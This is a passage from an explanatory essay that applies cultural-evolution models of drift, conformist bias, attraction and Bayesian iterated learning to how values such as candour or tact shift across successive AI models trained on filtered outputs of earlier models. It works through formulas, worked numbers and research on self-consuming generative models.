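| Content bias, 10% advantage for candour | 40% | 42% | 63% | 82% |
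| | 60% | 62% | 80% | 91% |
| Conformist bias, D = 0.3 | 40% | 39% | 17% | 1% |
| | 60% | 61% | 83% | 99% |

After one generation, the 60% lineage looks much the same in all three cases, so a single retraining is hardly enough to distinguish them. After twenty generations, attraction has brought the lineages within three points of each other, while conformity has moved them 98 points apart. Conformist bias amplifies whichever variant is more common, whatever its content. Content bias also makes lineages converge eventually, but always on a single variant, whereas linear attraction can stop at a mixture.

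Conformity and drift can look alike because both make each lineage more uniform and both can leave different lineages with different values. They differ in how often the initial majority variant takes over. Of a hundred lineages that all start at 60% candour, drift alone would eventually make about sixty entirely candid and forty entirely tactful, while conformity with large samples would make practically all of them candid. Near 50%, though, chance determines the outcome under conformity too. At 52%, with D = 0.3, conformity adds only 0.3 percentage points per generation, while the sampling error from 100 answers is about 5 points.

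### Strong attractors and weak selection

Sperber argued in 1996 that people reconstruct ideas so freely that attractors overwhelm any effect of choosing whom or what to copy. Henrich and Boyd accepted his description of learning for the sake of argument but denied that his conclusion followed.

Henrich and Boyd imagine beliefs about the Moon on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the Moon is a conscious being with moods and intentions, and at 1 it is a big rock. Mixed views are possible (the Moon's path obeys physical laws, say, but its colour shows its mood), but people find them hard to hold. Anyone who learns from a person below 0.6 therefore ends up halfway between that person's belief and 0, while anyone who learns from a person above 0.6 ends up halfway between that person's belief and 1. People whose beliefs are closer to 1 are also slightly more likely to be copied, by up to 5%. Henrich and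 Boyd simulated 200 people whose beliefs were initially spread evenly across the scale.

Each belief loses half its distance to the nearer attractor in every generation, so after five generations only 3% of the distance is left and practically everyone is at 0 or 1. The only remaining force is then the big-rock view's small advantage in being copied, which multiplies its odds by 1.05 per generation. Starting from about 40% of the population, that view passes 50% after nine generations and 95% after about seventy. So in this model the attractors set the two options and weak selection determines which one spreads. The stronger the attractors are, the more exactly the process resembles ordinary selection between two discrete variants.

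Acerbi and Mesoudi sum this up by saying that selection trumps attraction, provided at least one person starts on the favoured side. That is too strong for any finite population, because a variant with a single holder and a 5% advantage dies out by chance about nine times in ten. In their simulations, Henrich and Boyd found that drift could carry the population to 0 when the advantage or the population was small.

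Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that the result depends on treating attraction as deterministic, when Sperber had meant it to be probabilistic. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people cross the boundary only by learning from someone on the other side. Suppose instead that the big-rock view keeps its 5% advantage, but in each generation 10% of the people who would have acquired it slip to the other view, while 2% slip the opposite way. The big-rock view would then settle at 23% rather than 100%. Without selection, it would settle at 17%.

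Claidière and Sperber also objected that Henrich and Boyd had put the favoured belief exactly at one of the attractors. If a society most admired people with a mixed view at 0.7, its members would still end up at 1, because selection would only determine which side of 0.6 their beliefs fell on, and attraction moves beliefs above 0.6 to 1.

Acerbi and Mesoudi's model concerns smoking, and Buskell (2017) describes it in *What are cultural attractors?* People smoke between zero and thirty cigarettes a day. Each new smoker chooses someone to imitate, with a preference for those who smoke ten, and then adjusts the number toward one of two attractors. One attractor is at 25, and the other is at five in Buskell's account and at zero in Acerbi and Mesoudi's. If smokers choose whom to imitate at random, habits cluster around the attractors. If the preference for ten is strong, they cluster at ten.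 In between, both the preference and the attractors shape the result.

The reply seems mathematically right to me. Lineages of language models probably resemble the probabilistic version, since a mostly candid model still gives some tactful answers for its successor to learn from.

Researchers need to measure how much each force matters in practice, as Acerbi and Mesoudi conclude, because either side can get the answer it wants by choosing its assumptions.

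Henrich and Boyd's other two models hold up better. In one, inaccurate learning can still support stable traditions. Learners consult ten people, misread each of them a fifth of the time, and adopt whichever belief seems most common. If everyone holds belief A, only about 2% of learners adopt B, because the errors rarely outnumber the correct readings. A population where 60% hold A moves up to about 64% instead of toward an even split, so populations that start out different can stay different. If learners consulted only three people, conformity would be too weak to overcome this error rate, and every population would move to 50%.

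In the remaining model, everyone copies the most skilled of N people. The typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few are better than the original. Average skill rises if the natural logarithm of N is greater than α/β − 0.577. If the shortfall is four times the spread, skill rises only with at least 31 people. If the shortfall then doubles but the spread triples, nine are enough. Variation between copies therefore helps, as long as someone can recognise the best ones. Developers rely on the same effect when they have a model write many answers and train on the best ones.

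### One theory or two

Claidière and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by making selection a special case of attraction. They describe a population with a table that gives, for each pair of variants, how many new instances of one result from each existing instance of the other. The table describes ordinary selection if variants produce only their own kind, apart from rare mutations, and transformation if they also produce one another.

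One example uses invented numbers for the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and can pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" rises from 0.1% of uses to 44% in a single step and eventually settles at 86%. Both pronunciations reproduce themselves at the same rate, so all of the change comes from people converting one into the other.

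Small changes to such a table can produce very different dynamics. Suppose each instance of two variants produces one new instance of its own kind and removes 0.1 of the other. If the more common variant starts at 60%, it rises to 62.2% in one step and keeps rising, much as it does under conformity. If each instance instead adds 0.1 of the other variant, the more common one falls to 58.2%, and the two eventually become equal. Claidière and colleagues compare this second table to a two-party system in which each party's success drives some voters to its rival.

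The tables are a convenient common notation, but Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that little else follows from them. If attraction includes selection, conformity and prestige, it covers every kind of directed cultural change, for which we already have the term "cultural evolution". They prefer to limit attraction to the changes people make to a variant as they learn it. In that sense, they say, it is the same as guided variation, which Boyd and Richerson modelled in 1985, and most of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis. Five years later, Acerbi (2020) still broadly held this view, though he had changed his mind on many specific points.

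Buskell objects that guided variation begins with accurate learning and changes the result afterwards, possibly over years, whereas Sperber's transformations happen during learning. The same linear formula describes both, so the shares alone aren't enough to distinguish them. If a value shifts while a new model is learning from its predecessor's answers, a developer might prevent the shift with more or clearer examples. But if the shift comes from later reinforcement learning, better examples would probably do little, because that training would undo their effect.

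Whether a change counts as selection or transformation also depends on the unit. Acerbi and Mesoudi imagine a person who holds ideas X, Y and Z and a learner who picks up only X and Y. Each idea the learner picked up is intact, which looks like selection among ideas, but the learner's whole set of ideas is a transformed version of the other person's. A filter on training data can be described in the same two ways. It selects among individual answers without changing any of them, and the successor that learns from the remaining answers is a transformed version of the model that wrote them. Either description works as long as people say whether they are counting answers or models.

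Experiments can separate the two processes once the unit is fixed. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas in which people either retold stories from memory or chose which unaltered stories to read and pass on. Disgusting material did better under both procedures. Material low in disgust disappeared when people could only choose, but some of it survived when they could only retell, which suggests that selection had the larger effect. Since both processes favored the same material, the study can't show which would prevail if they favored different material.

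### Naming a pattern and explaining it

If successive models become more tactful, saying that tact is an attractor does not explain the change, on Sperber's view. In a 1996 passage that Buskell quotes, he wrote that "to say that there is an attractor is not to give a causal explanation". An attractor in his sense is a statistical pattern, and the explanation has to come from the causes of that pattern, which he and his collaborators call factors of attraction. Sperber, the theory's founder, therefore accepted in advance the charge that attractors merely redescribe the facts.

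The risk of circularity is greatest under Claidière and colleagues' definition of an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. "Tact spread because it was an attractor" then means that tact spread because it tended to spread. The definition also gives an odd result in their own example, where "day-ta" counts as an attractor if it starts at 0.1%, because its share rises, but not if it starts at 95%, because its share falls toward 86%.

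Buskell finds four different meanings of "attractor" in the literature: a pattern in how individuals alter variants, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that is becoming more common, and an equilibrium where the shares settle. These coincide when attraction is the only process involved, which may be why nobody had noticed the ambiguity. They differ in the smoking model, where a strong enough preference for imitating people who smoke ten a day makes habits cluster at ten, even though the smokers' own adjustments tend toward other numbers. Anyone who inferred the learners' tendencies from where the population ended up would get them wrong. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI models, because their final values reflect the filters as well as the learners.

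Researchers can use an attractor to make predictions before they know what causes it. If a lineage's candour goes from 60% to 70% and then to 75%, the second step is half the size of the first, so s is 0.5 and x* must be 80%. A lineage that starts at 95% should fall to 87.5% in the next generation. If it rises instead, the claim of a single attractor at 80% is wrong. The claim is therefore testable, but it doesn't explain why the attractor is at 80%.

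*Selection and attraction in cultural evolution* (Sperber, 1997) sets a higher standard for explanation by asking that a complicated causal relationship be broken down into simpler ones. The account of colour words comes close to meeting it. Researchers can study colour vision without looking at any dictionary, and the same facts about vision explain why "red" is more stable than "crimson". For AI models, a comparable explanation might identify a reward model that scores tactful answers higher, measure the difference in scores on answers not used in training, and predict how far the lineage will move. Changing the reward model should then move the attractor. A developer who didn't know the cause would have to re-estimate x* and s after replacing the reward model.

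The kind of cause also affects what to expect next. Buskell sorts causes into reconstructive learning, motivation and ecology. Ecological causes are features of the surroundings, such as a lack of clay that keeps people from making pots. His example of motivation, taken from the anthropologist Olivier Morin, is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid at the back. The Qing dynasty made it compulsory on pain of death, and it spread across China for reasons that had little to do with how well people remembered or understood it. A motivational cause influences which known behaviour someone chooses, so the alternatives may survive unused and return once the pressure stops. If AI models stop giving blunt answers because a reward model penalises bluntness, they may still be capable of it, and changing the reward could bring it back fairly quickly. If bluntness has disappeared because each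 successor failed to learn it from the examples, changing the reward may not be enough, and the developer may have to supply new examples of it.

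## How filters and reward models create attractors

The image generator Midjourney offers four versions of each picture a user requests, and the user can have one enlarged. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, contains only the enlarged ones, so users' choices filter the training data of later models that use it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if every generation trains on data filtered this way.

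In their model, a reward r(x) measures how much the chooser, who can be a person or a reward model, favors output x. Each round, the current model independently produces K candidates, and the chooser picks one with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). With two candidates whose rewards differ by 0.5, the chooser picks the higher-reward one 62% of the time. The next model reproduces the distribution of the chosen outputs exactly.

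### From choices to growth rates

Let p(x) be the share of output x in the current model. A candidate x wins with probability e^r(x)/(e^r(x) + S), where S is the sum of e^r over its K − 1 competitors. Since x could be any of the K candidates, its share among the winners is

p'(x) = p(x) × E[K e^r(x)/(e^r(x) + S)],

where E means the average over random sets of competitors. The fraction in brackets is always below K, so no output can become more than K times as common in one round.

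If K is large, the candidate's own term hardly matters, and S is close to K times the average of e^r over all the model's outputs. Call that average A. The K cancels, leaving

p'(x) = p(x)e^r(x)/A.

This is another case of content bias. A is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the odds of one output against another by e raised to the difference in their rewards. After t rounds, p(x) is proportional to its starting value times e^(t·r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the same formula. It maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and t rounds of choosing are equivalent to a penalty with weight 1/t. Developers who repeatedly train on the winners are therefore doing preference training.

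Suppose 5% of a model's answers express concern for insects, and those answers score 0.5 higher than the rest. The odds of such an answer start at 1 to 19 and grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, each generation. Their share rises to 8%, 12.5%, 19%, 28% and 39%, passes 50% in the sixth generation, and reaches 95% in the twelfth. Under neutral drift, the expected share would stay at 5%.

Choosing between two candidates per round instead of from a large pool slows this down, so the same value passes one half only in the thirteenth generation.

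If the developer dropped the filter after the sixth generation, the expected share would stay at 51%, because nothing would pull it back to 5%. Riis similarly proves that a sufficiently flexible learner trained on filtered text reproduces the filtered frequencies without applying the filter.

### Why the reward stops rising

Write s for e^r. After one round with many candidates, the average of s is E[s²]/E[s], which equals

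E[s] + Var(s)/E[s].

So the average of s rises by the variance of s divided by its current mean. It rises quickly while the outputs differ a lot in reward, and stops rising once they all score the same. For any K of two or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance divided by the highest value of s. The average can't exceed that highest value, so the rises must add up to a finite amount, and the variance therefore shrinks to zero.

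Their Theorem 2.1 shows that if the first model gives some probability to the highest-scoring outputs, the process converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled to add up to one. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) also proves convergence when choosers are noisy and disagree with one another, but the highest-scoring outputs must still have some probability at the start.

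### Values that the reward doesn't score

Outputs with equal rewards increase their share at the same rate, so selection doesn't change the ratio between them. If 60% of the top-scoring answers are candid and 40% are tactful, the mix stays at 60:40 in an infinitely large training set. In a finite set, random sampling makes the mix drift. A strong filter on one value can therefore leave another to change mostly by chance.

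This holds only if the two values are unrelated. Suppose 80% of the answers that mention insects are candid, compared with 59% of the others, so that 60% of all answers are candid. As concern for insects spreads, candour rises too, reaching 70% after six generations and eventually 80%. Someone who tracked only candour would see it move towards 80% in every lineage and might conclude that the reward model favoured candour, even though the model had never scored it.

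Ferbach and colleagues observed something like this in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 of them. The reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, which in principle favours no class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Repeated runs gave similar curves, which suggests a bias in the classifier rather than drift. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose somewhat.

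### Filters combined with reference data

Reference data can stop a filter at a mixture. Let η be the share of each training set that consists of selected model outputs, with reference data making up the rest. If 5% of the reference examples show concern for insects, the value settles where

p = (1 − η) × 0.05 + η × p e^0.5/(1 + p(e^0.5 − 1)).

When reference data make up 10% of the training set, p settles at an attractor of 76%. The attractor falls to 42% with 25% reference data and to 11% with 50%.

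With a filter, unlike under drift, the share of reference data in the training set matters more than the number of reference examples, because the filter acts on all the other data. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that a lineage stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates each output is chosen from. With four candidates, the result applies only when that share is below a quarter.

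### Two choosers

Commercial models usually pass through more than one filter. A developer selects training examples, and users then decide which answers to share or upvote. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a developer and a public who take turns choosing outputs, each with a fixed reward. If the two share any favourite outputs, only those survive, in their original proportions. If they share none, the researchers conclude that the developer's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them.

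The second conclusion depends on how the public's choices enter the loop. If every training example had to pass both filters, the two rewards would add. Suppose the developer scores blunt answers at 1, gentle answers at 0, and answers that combine the two at 0.7, while the public scores them at 0, 1 and 0.7. The combined answers would total 1.4 and the others 1 each, so the combined answers would take over, even though neither the developer nor the public scores them highest.

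Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let the choosers alternate at random instead. For each training example, the first reward applies with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Their general result is that both sides' favourites can survive, with shares close to q and 1 − q if each reward strongly separates them. The simplest case has an exact solution. Suppose candid answers score Δ higher than tactful ones under the first reward and Δ lower under the second. With many candidates, setting the new share of candour equal to the old one gives

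p* = (q(e^Δ + 1) − 1)/(e^Δ − 1).

If the first reward applies 70% of the time, candour settles at 72% when Δ is 3, at 76% when Δ is 2, and at 93% when Δ is 1. When Δ is 0.5, the formula gives more than 100%, so tact dies out.

When tact is rare, its share changes by an average factor of q e^(−Δ) + (1 − q)e^Δ per round. That factor is about 6 when Δ is 3, so tact recovers, but only 0.92 when Δ is 0.5, so tact becomes rarer. Giving a minority 30% of the choices therefore protects its values only if its preference for them is strong enough. Researchers who want to preserve several values by using several reward models should check how far apart the scores are, as well as how often each model is used.

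### Preferences that follow the model

People's tastes depend partly on what they have been reading. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents users' preferences as weights on features of an output, such as its topic or style. The reward is the match between the output's features and those weights, multiplied by a constant τ for how sharply users discriminate between outputs. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

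In one example, users start with no preference between candour and tact, and the model is candid 60% of the time. With τ = 1 and β = 0.5, the users' first round of choices leaves that share unchanged, but reading mostly candid answers gives them a slight preference for candour. Candour then reaches 66% in the third generation, 85% in the sixth and 95% in the eighth. A model that started at 40% would become almost entirely tactful over the same period. This resembles conformist bias, although no user is trying to conform.

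Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the system can settle on any single variant, with users' preferences matching it. They say their results show that whichever variant has an early advantage wins, but for variants with unrelated features, their theorem covers only a leader that already accounts for more than 87.5% of outputs and that users already strongly prefer.

In experiments with more ordinary starting points, they retrained an image model on its own CIFAR-10 pictures, beginning with about 10% in each class. When simulated users initially preferred planes, planes made up over 95% of the output after 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats became dominant. But these runs are weak evidence about changing preferences, because with β at 0.01, the preference weights could move at most about 18% of the way toward the model's output in 20 rounds. Fixed preferences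 would have led to much the same result. In a more informative run with β = 0.3, the preference for planes first weakened, because the model was still producing a varied mix, and then recovered as planes became more common.

Enough reference data removes the dependence on the start. Wei and colleagues prove that there is exactly one end point, which every lineage reaches, if

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

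At τ = 1, the condition requires reference data to make up more than 99.7% of the training set. But in the example of candour and tact, a third is enough if the reference data are evenly balanced and each choice is among many candidates. With a fifth, the lineage that started at 60% settles at 81%, and the one that started at 40% settles at 19%.

At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the theorem allows roughly one selected example in ten billion. Yet when 90% of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed nearly equal whether users initially preferred planes or cats. The researchers acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

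A developer can also choose what the reference data contain. In one comparison, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output while users preferred planes. Reference data spread evenly over the ten classes left all four below 8%, even when they made up half of the training set. Weighting the reference data toward the four classes kept them all above 8% with reference data as only a third of the training set.

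### Publishing what is typical or what is good

A filter can also act on patterns that span long stretches of text. Riis lets his n-gram models, which have a short memory, look several words ahead before publishing. His Theorem 2 compares descriptive publication, where the models publish whatever is typical of the existing text, with normative publication, where they score candidates against a standard, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

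In the sequence 0011 repeated forever, 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow either symbol. A learner that sees only the previous symbol therefore writes random coin flips, which preserve the shares of each symbol and each pair but lose the repeating pattern. By Theorem 2, descriptive publication drives text toward this condition, where a short memory can reproduce everything that remains and looking ahead brings no benefit. Normative publication can keep the longer pattern.

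Riis ran both rules for 40 generations from the same starting point. He measured how much the text differed from anything a short-memory model could write, on a scale with a maximum of about 4.64 bits. The difference fell to nearly zero under the descriptive rule and settled at 2.57 bits under the normative one.

The normative half of the theorem is nearly true by definition, since it covers only standards that demand structure beyond the learner's short memory. Preserving structure also doesn't guarantee variety. When Riis filtered the Conan Doyle text for continuations that the model could extend without shortening its memory, the result was more repetitive. If values behave similarly, training on typical answers may remove an exception that depends on a detail several paragraphs back, such as revealing a secret when someone is in danger. Rewarding models for handling that exception correctly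 could preserve it, but might also make every model handle it in the same words.

### What the designer chooses and what history chooses

With one fixed reward, the designer chooses which variants survive, but their proportions depend on the first model's habits. Two companies that used the same reward model would become more alike on the values it scores, while their differences on unrelated values would persist or drift. A designer can also control the proportions by setting q when alternating between strongly opposed rewards, or by adding plenty of reference data. If users' preferences follow the model and reference data are scarce, even the surviving variant can depend on history. The designer may then see users happily choosing the model's answers and take this as proof that the model learned what users originally wanted.

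In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues argue that these limits on the designer are unavoidable. They state that when two choosers have different favourites, no repeated selection of this kind can keep both favourites, give both choosers equal influence, and lead to the same result from every start. Their later model seems to be a counterexample. If the two rewards apply equally often and are equally strong, the formula above gives p* = 50%. Both variants survive, neither chooser has more influence, and the starting share doesn't affect the result as long as both variants are present. The impossibility may hold for choosers who act one after the other, but the claim as worded is too broad.

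### Imperfect learners and changing rewards

These theorems mostly assume that each model fits its training data exactly, so a learner's own prior has no influence. Wei and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news articles on four topics. The model's output was uneven even when the training data were evenly divided among the topics. World news reached only about 37.5% of the level the theory predicted. To get 15% world news, the researchers had to plan for 40%, and they got 14%. The filter pushed the model in the predicted direction, with sports rising above 90% in ten rounds when users preferred it, but the model's prior clearly affected the amounts.

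The theorems also leave out sampling error. If only one training example expresses concern for insects, the value will die out by chance about a third of the time, despite its advantage.

Finally, developers replace their reward models. When the reward changes between rounds, an output's growth depends on the sum of its rewards over time. A value that gains 0.5 in each of six rounds and loses 0.5 in each of the next six returns to 5%, provided it never disappeared.

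Rewards can also depend on the prompt. A reward model may give higher scores to candour about a medical result and to tact in a letter of condolence. If developers choose among answers to the same prompt, both values can persist indefinitely, each in the setting where it scores higher, and a measurement that averages over all prompts may show no change.

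## Telling drift from attraction: a combined model and the record of human culture

A learner that copies its sample exactly will drift, and one that ignores the sample goes straight to its own prior. Most learners fall in between, and a model called Bayesian iterated learning describes them. Each learner sees examples the previous learner produced, infers the rule behind them, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends. They studied human languages, but their proof covers anything a learner infers from examples.

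### Sampling a rule or picking the best one

Let h be a hypothesis, such as "the rule is to be candid", and d the examples. The prior P(h) is the probability the learner gives h beforehand, and P(d|h) is the probability that someone who follows h would produce d. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of h after seeing the examples:

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d).

Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. The prior can reflect anything that makes the hypothesis easier or harder to learn, including limited memory or earlier data about other subjects. For a language model, that earlier data would include pretraining.

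The learner might then choose a rule by sampling from its posterior, so that if candour has a posterior of 70%, it adopts candour 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish prove that in a chain of such learners, the probability of adopting each rule converges to its prior probability. Suppose one learner's rule is drawn from the prior. Its examples then have the probabilities P(d) that the next learner expects, so the next learner adopts rule h with probability Σ P(h|d)P(d), summed over all possible data d, which equals P(h). The probabilities therefore stay the same from one learner to the next once they match the prior, and if every rule can eventually lead to every other, they approach the prior from any starting point. The amount of data each learner sees affects only how fast this happens.

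A single chain, however, keeps switching between candour and tact. If the prior gives candour a 60% probability, then in the long run about 60% of chains are candid at any moment.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, which we can replace with a rule of candour and a rule of tact. The two rules call for the same answer in half of all situations. Each learner sees one example, 5% of examples break the rule that produced them, and the prior for candour is 60%. Their formulas give linear attraction with the prior as the attractor, since the probability of candour moves about three fifths of the remaining distance to 60% in each generation.

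The result changes if learners pick the most probable rule instead of sampling. When an example fits both rules, the learner always chooses candour, because candour has the higher prior. Even a slight preference therefore decides every ambiguous case, and candour ends up with a probability of 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%.

The exaggeration depends on some examples fitting both rules. If the two rules never agreed, every example would be informative, and candour would end at 50%, below its prior. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can count as picking the best hypothesis. A lineage of AI models might therefore exaggerate a slight leaning wherever its training examples are ambiguous.

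Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, show how large the exaggeration can be. Their miniature languages put each of four meanings into one of four classes, somewhat as verbs belong to conjugations. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, with all four meanings in the same class, and the prior gives these a combined probability of 2.3%. When each learner sees ten examples and picks the most probable language, that combined probability ends up at 58%. With three examples it ends up at 84%, because learners who see fewer examples rely more on the prior.

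In another simulation, Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, and the common ones were more likely to keep an irregular form. In English, too, the ten most frequent verbs all have irregular past tenses. An exception to a value might likewise survive if it comes up every day but disappear if it comes up once in a million conversations.

### Drift and attraction in one formula

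So far each learner has followed one rule at a time. Learners can also estimate a share, such as the proportion of candid answers, and Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, analyse this case. Suppose a learner sees N answers, of which x are candid. Its prior is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over all shares from 0 to 100%. Beta(8,2) has an average of 80% and works as if the learner remembered ten earlier answers, eight candid and two tactful. The average of the posterior is

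(x + 8)/(N + 10).

If the previous model's share was p, then x is Np on average, and the expected new share is

p + [10/(N + 10)](0.8 − p).

With N = 100, the share moves 10/110, or about 9%, of the remaining distance to 80% in each generation. A lineage that starts at 50% is expected to reach 52.7% after one generation, 61% after five and 68% after ten. In Gilestro's model, adding ten reference examples to every training set would have exactly the same effect, so the prior acts like a small archive available to every learner.

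The actual share varies around these expected values because x is a random sample. *Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) shows that chains of such learners are equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model with mutation, in which copying sometimes turns one variant into another. In the example, the prior has the same effect as replacing one answer in eleven with a draw from a source that is 80% candid.

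Drift and attraction are the two extremes of this model. Let M be the number of remembered answers that the prior is worth, and x* their share of candour. If M is zero, the learner simply copies its sample, and only drift is left. If M is positive, the average over many lineages approaches x*, and the variance between lineages settles at

x*(1 − x*)/(2M + 1 + M²/N).

When x* is 80%, N is a million and M is 1,000, lineages typically end up within one percentage point of 80%. When M is 10, the typical distance from 80% is about 9 points. When M is 0.1, the distance is 37 points, and most lineages are close to 0% or 100% at any given time, much as they would be under pure drift.

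These figures assume that the learner uses the average of its posterior. If it samples from the posterior instead, the pull is the same but the noise is greater. For Beta(8,2), the final distance is then about 12 points, which is the spread of the prior. A learner that takes the most probable share uses (x + 7)/(N + 8), which leads to an average of 87.5%, the peak of the prior.

### What more data changes

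The table shows lineages that start at 50% under the Beta(8,2) prior. The final spread is the standard deviation between lineages after a very long time.

| Answers per generation (N) | Distance to 80% covered per generation | Sampling noise in one generation | Expected share after 10 generations | Generations to halve the distance | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 4.5 points | 68% | 7 | 8.5 points |
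| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.6 points | 53% | 70 | 8.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 points | 50.3% | 693 | 8.7 points |

More data slows the change but hardly affects where the lineages end up. As the number of answers per generation, N, grows, the prior's pull shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With 10,000 answers per generation, noise typically moves a lineage by about 1.6 points over ten generations, whereas the prior moves it by 0.3. Someone who watched for only ten generations would see only drift, even though the prior determines the eventual result.

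A filter's effect, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of examples. Giving candid answers a 10% advantage has the same effect on a thousand answers as on a million. Developers could use this difference to find the cause of a shift by retraining with ten times as many examples. If the shift nearly disappears, it probably came from the learner's prior. If it stays the same size, a filter is more likely.

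Steadily growing samples can entirely prevent the slide to the prior. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove that with finitely many hypotheses, the number of examples only needs to grow with the logarithm of the generation number. Suppose one rule produces candid answers 80% of the time and its only rival 20% of the time, and learners give the candid rule a prior probability of 20%. By their first theorem, 59 examples in the first generation, 85 in the tenth and 136 in the thousandth are enough to give every learner at least a 95% chance of adopting the candid rule. For continuous quantities, their results require much faster growth, roughly in proportion to the number of generations, if each learner has a single teacher.

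### What each process leaves behind

The next table compares drift with two directed processes. In the first, every lineage moves toward the same mixture of variants, called a shared attractor. In the second, called amplification of the leader, the more common of two variants becomes even more common, as happens under conformist bias.

| | Neutral drift | Shared attractor | Amplification of the leader |
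|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many lineages | Stays at the starting share | Moves to the attractor | Moves toward the variant that leads in most lineages |
| Spread between lineages that start alike | Grows until each has a single variant | Grows to a limited width | Stays small unless they start near 50% |
| Dependence on the start | The starting share is the chance of takeover | Disappears over time | The initial leader usually wins |
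| Rare variants | Most vanish and a few take over | Approach the attractor's share, even after a loss | Vanish faster than under drift |
| Homogenization within a model | Yes, but slow with large samples | Only if the attractor is less mixed than the start | Yes |
| Homogenization between models | No | Yes, if they start far apart | Only between lineages with the same initial leader |

A filter that always favours candour fits the middle column, with an attractor at 100%, except that it can't bring back a variant that has disappeared. The table also assumes that the process stays the same over time and the lineages are independent.

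### One curve with several explanations

Suppose a lineage starts with 50% candid answers and reaches 68% after ten generations of 100 answers each. The Beta(8,2) prior predicts this rise, and so does a filter that gives candid answers an 8% advantage. Their predictions differ by only two points in the fifth generation, while a single round of sampling adds about five points of noise. Drift alone could also produce the rise, because about 12% of purely drifting lineages would rise at least that far.

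An average of 68% across ten separate lineages would practically rule out drift. Under drift, that average would typically stay within five points of 50% and would reach 68% only about once in ten thousand attempts. The filter and the prior would still look alike, but starting some lineages at 95% would distinguish them. Over ten generations, the prior would lower those lineages to about 86%, while the filter would raise them to nearly 98%.

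Replicate lineages also help when the filter changes over time. If a reward model favours candour one year and tact the next, the changes in a single lineage can look random. In several lineages that use the same reward model, candour would rise and fall together, whereas independent drift would change it in unrelated ways.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people tend to study the variants that succeeded. A variant that starts at 2% in drifting lineages with samples of 200 will take over in only a few of them. In those few, its share rises to 2.5% on average in the first generation, just as it would with a 25% advantage. *Words as alleles* reports that a neutral model can even produce the S-shaped curve common in language change, in which a variant spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. That curve is easy to mistake for a sign of selection.

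A good fit to a drift model doesn't identify the copying process either. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, models speakers who remember past uses of competing words and repeat one at random. They can replace one memory at a time or several, and learn from themselves or from others. The same equation describes all these versions under fairly broad conditions, and only the timescale differs.

Blythe nevertheless recommends neutral change as a null model, partly because linguists would learn something from rejecting it. His example is the debate over whether new dialects form through contact between speakers or through imitation of admired groups. Neutral drift corresponds closely to the contact theory, but speakers who adapt to one another might still overuse the majority form, which would violate neutrality without involving prestige. Rejecting drift would therefore not by itself support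 the prestige theory.

### Names, pots and verbs

Bentley and colleagues' evidence for drift in baby names and pottery came mainly from how common each variant was. These data have no replicate lineages or controlled starting points, so they provide little information about most rows of the table above.

English verbs offer a better test because large collections of dated texts show how their forms changed. In 2017, Mitchell Newberry and colleagues examined 36 verbs with competing past tenses, such as "dived" and "dove", in two centuries of American English. They used a test from genetics that divides each change in a form's share by the size of change expected from drift. The results should average about zero under drift alone, while selection should move the average above or below zero.

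The test rejected drift for only six verbs. The irregular form gained in four of them, which is surprising if speakers mostly simplify. Newberry and colleagues suggested that rhyme was responsible. For example, "dove" rhymes with "drove", a word people used more often once they had cars. They also found stronger drift in rarer words, as expected, because chance has larger effects in small samples.

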